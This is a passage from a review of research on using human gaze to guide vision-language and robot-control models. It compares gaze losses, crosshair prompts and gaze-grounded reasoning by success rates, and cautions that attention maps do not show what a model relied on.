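The related *Gaze-VLM* (2025) needs no gaze data at test time and reports gains of up to 11% for predicting events and 8% for describing current activity. Human evaluators also found fewer mentions of things that were not in the video. Neither paper's reported results establish that the attention map shows what the model based a description on.

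### Robot control

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, a written instruction and a robot's joint positions, and outputs the robot's next movements. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, applied a gaze loss to such models. They summarised the instruction in a single query vector and computed its attention over the image patches in the last vision-language layer. The loss was the KL divergence between a gaze map and this attention, KL(gaze map ‖ attention).

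Robot recordings rarely include gaze, so another network predicted most of these maps from short video clips. After training, the robot needs neither an eye tracker nor the gaze predictor. On the simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. OpenVLA, a model with a different design, improved from 68.5% to 74.2%. In three tasks with a real robot, the success rate rose by 8 to 12 points.

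The gain was uneven. In one part of LIBERO, the robot has to pick up a bowl from ten positions, and average success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. About half of this increase came from one position, next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success did not change at four positions and fell at two.

Average success on LIBERO depended heavily on the strength of the loss, λ. It was 90.8% with λ at 0.001, 82.2% at 0.01 and 41.6% at 10. A robot needs information from places where a person is not looking, such as the edge of the table, and a strong loss penalizes attention to them. Supervising the average attention of all layers worked less well than supervising the last layer (87.0% against 95.5% on the bowl tasks).

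Pani and Yang included control targets, which most of the gaze experiments on text lacked. On the bowl tasks, a target that gave every patch the same weight lowered success to 57.1%. Gaze that the DeepGaze network predicted from single still images gave 86.3%, about the same as no target. The benefit therefore depended on where the target directed attention, and gaze predicted from movement over time seems to contain information that gaze predicted from still images lacks. A target that marked the bowl and the plate would have shown whether that information is specific to human gaze or is just the location of the relevant objects.

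The paper offers heatmaps and an overlap score as evidence of interpretability. The ten patches with the most attention contained 19% of the gaze before supervision and 51% after it. The heatmaps and the score both measure how closely attention matches gaze, which the loss had trained the model to do. Pani and Yang also replaced one camera's image with a blank one, and the gaze-trained model again did better (64.3% against 56.3%). This tests robustness to a missing camera, but not whether the robot relied on the patches with high attention.

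Recorded gaze also improved robot control in *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people steered a robot through 40 tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen showing the robot's camera picture. An operator sees one camera view at a time but the model receives several, so the researchers used the scene's geometry to transfer each gaze point to the other views. With the same KL loss, average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

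On the LIBERO bowl tasks, adding gaze raised the success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. The model without gaze had scored 85.9% on the same benchmark in the earlier paper, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. Pani and colleagues likewise found that gaze worked best as a mild constraint, and that real gaze was a better target than generic patterns of attention. They measured success rates and the accuracy of the gaze transfer, and showed pictures of the attention, but did not evaluate faithfulness.

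### Showing the robot where to look

Gaze can also be added to the model's input instead of being used in a loss. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image where the human operator had looked, and fine-tuned the model on these images. When the robot works alone, a small separate network predicts the gaze point and the program draws the crosshair there. *Gaze Prompts* compares this method with the KL loss of Pani and Yang, using the same recorded gaze. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 50 attempts that succeeded.

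| Task | No gaze | Gaze loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 38 | 60 | 72 |
| Stack cubes in order | 30 | 44 | 52 |
| Clear a table | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Fold a towel | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18 | 44 | 72 |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| Average | 26.3 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

The crosshair did best on every task, and the gaze loss made performance worse on two. In the bowl task, Zhou and colleagues also ran the crosshair-trained model without the crosshair. Success fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% achieved with the gaze loss. This suggests that training with gaze helped in either form, and that the crosshair's updated hint at every moment added the rest of the improvement. The evidence is limited because the drop was seven attempts out of 50 and the model had never trained on this task without a crosshair.

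The comparison also puts the gaze loss at some disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues kept the original value of λ instead of tuning it for their robot. Pani and Yang had found that a tenfold change in λ could remove the whole benefit. Each result comes from a single training run.

For the rolling ball, they tested different positions for the crosshair. A random position gave 10% success and the ball's current position 12%, no better than the 14% without a crosshair. A simple calculation of where the ball would be about half a second later gave 38%, and predicted gaze gave 52%. Operators looked near the catching point almost a second before they moved the arm, so gaze is useful here because it indicates where the ball will be. But the calculation achieved 24 of the 38 percentage points gained with gaze, so a simple substitute again produced much of the gain, as word frequency did for text.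 The remaining difference is seven catches in 50 attempts and could be chance.

Zhou and colleagues also kept the scene the same and changed the instruction from red bowls to yellow ones. The attention map shifted more in the model with the gaze loss than in the ordinary one, and most in the model with the crosshair. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a map that did not change with the instruction would be a poor explanation. The shift does not show that the robot's movements depended on the regions with high attention. Removing the crosshair tests only whether the model relied on the crosshair.

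### Following every fixation or only some

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, asked how closely a model should imitate human gaze. Their models write out their reasoning and attach a point in the image to each step, such as the chart bar that the step is about. The researchers recorded people's gaze in 7,109 trials of chart reading, counting and visual search. They then had a larger model write reasoning for these trials under different rules for using the fixations, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on that reasoning without an attention loss.

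They scored agreement with gaze in bits per fixation. A score of 1 means a map built from the model's points gives human fixations about twice the probability that a uniform map would. Two halves of the human gaze data scored 1.97 against each other. They then trained some models in a second stage, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and did not use gaze.

| Use of fixations in the training examples | Accuracy | Gaze agreement | Accuracy after second stage | Gaze agreement after second stage |
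|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between trials | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions, other points allowed | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

Requiring a reasoning step for every fixation gave the highest agreement in the first stage, but accuracy was more than nine points lower than when fixations were used more loosely. People look back at things they have forgotten and recheck things they have seen. Sarch and colleagues found that models trained on every fixation often re-examined the image until their reasoning became confused or repeated the same steps.

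In the shuffled control, fixations from unrelated trials gave the same accuracy as the correct ones, so under this strict rule, matching fixations to their trials affected only the similarity to gaze. Even the loosest use of gaze improved accuracy by only 1.1 points over no gaze, and this advantage disappeared after the second stage.

Gaze training did improve the match between the model's words and its points. After the second stage, 84.1% of the points were on or near what the step described, compared with 79.8% without gaze training. This makes the reasoning easier for a person to check, but it doesn't establish that the model used those places to reach its answer. Sarch and colleagues also say that their agreement score does not measure the model's internal attention.
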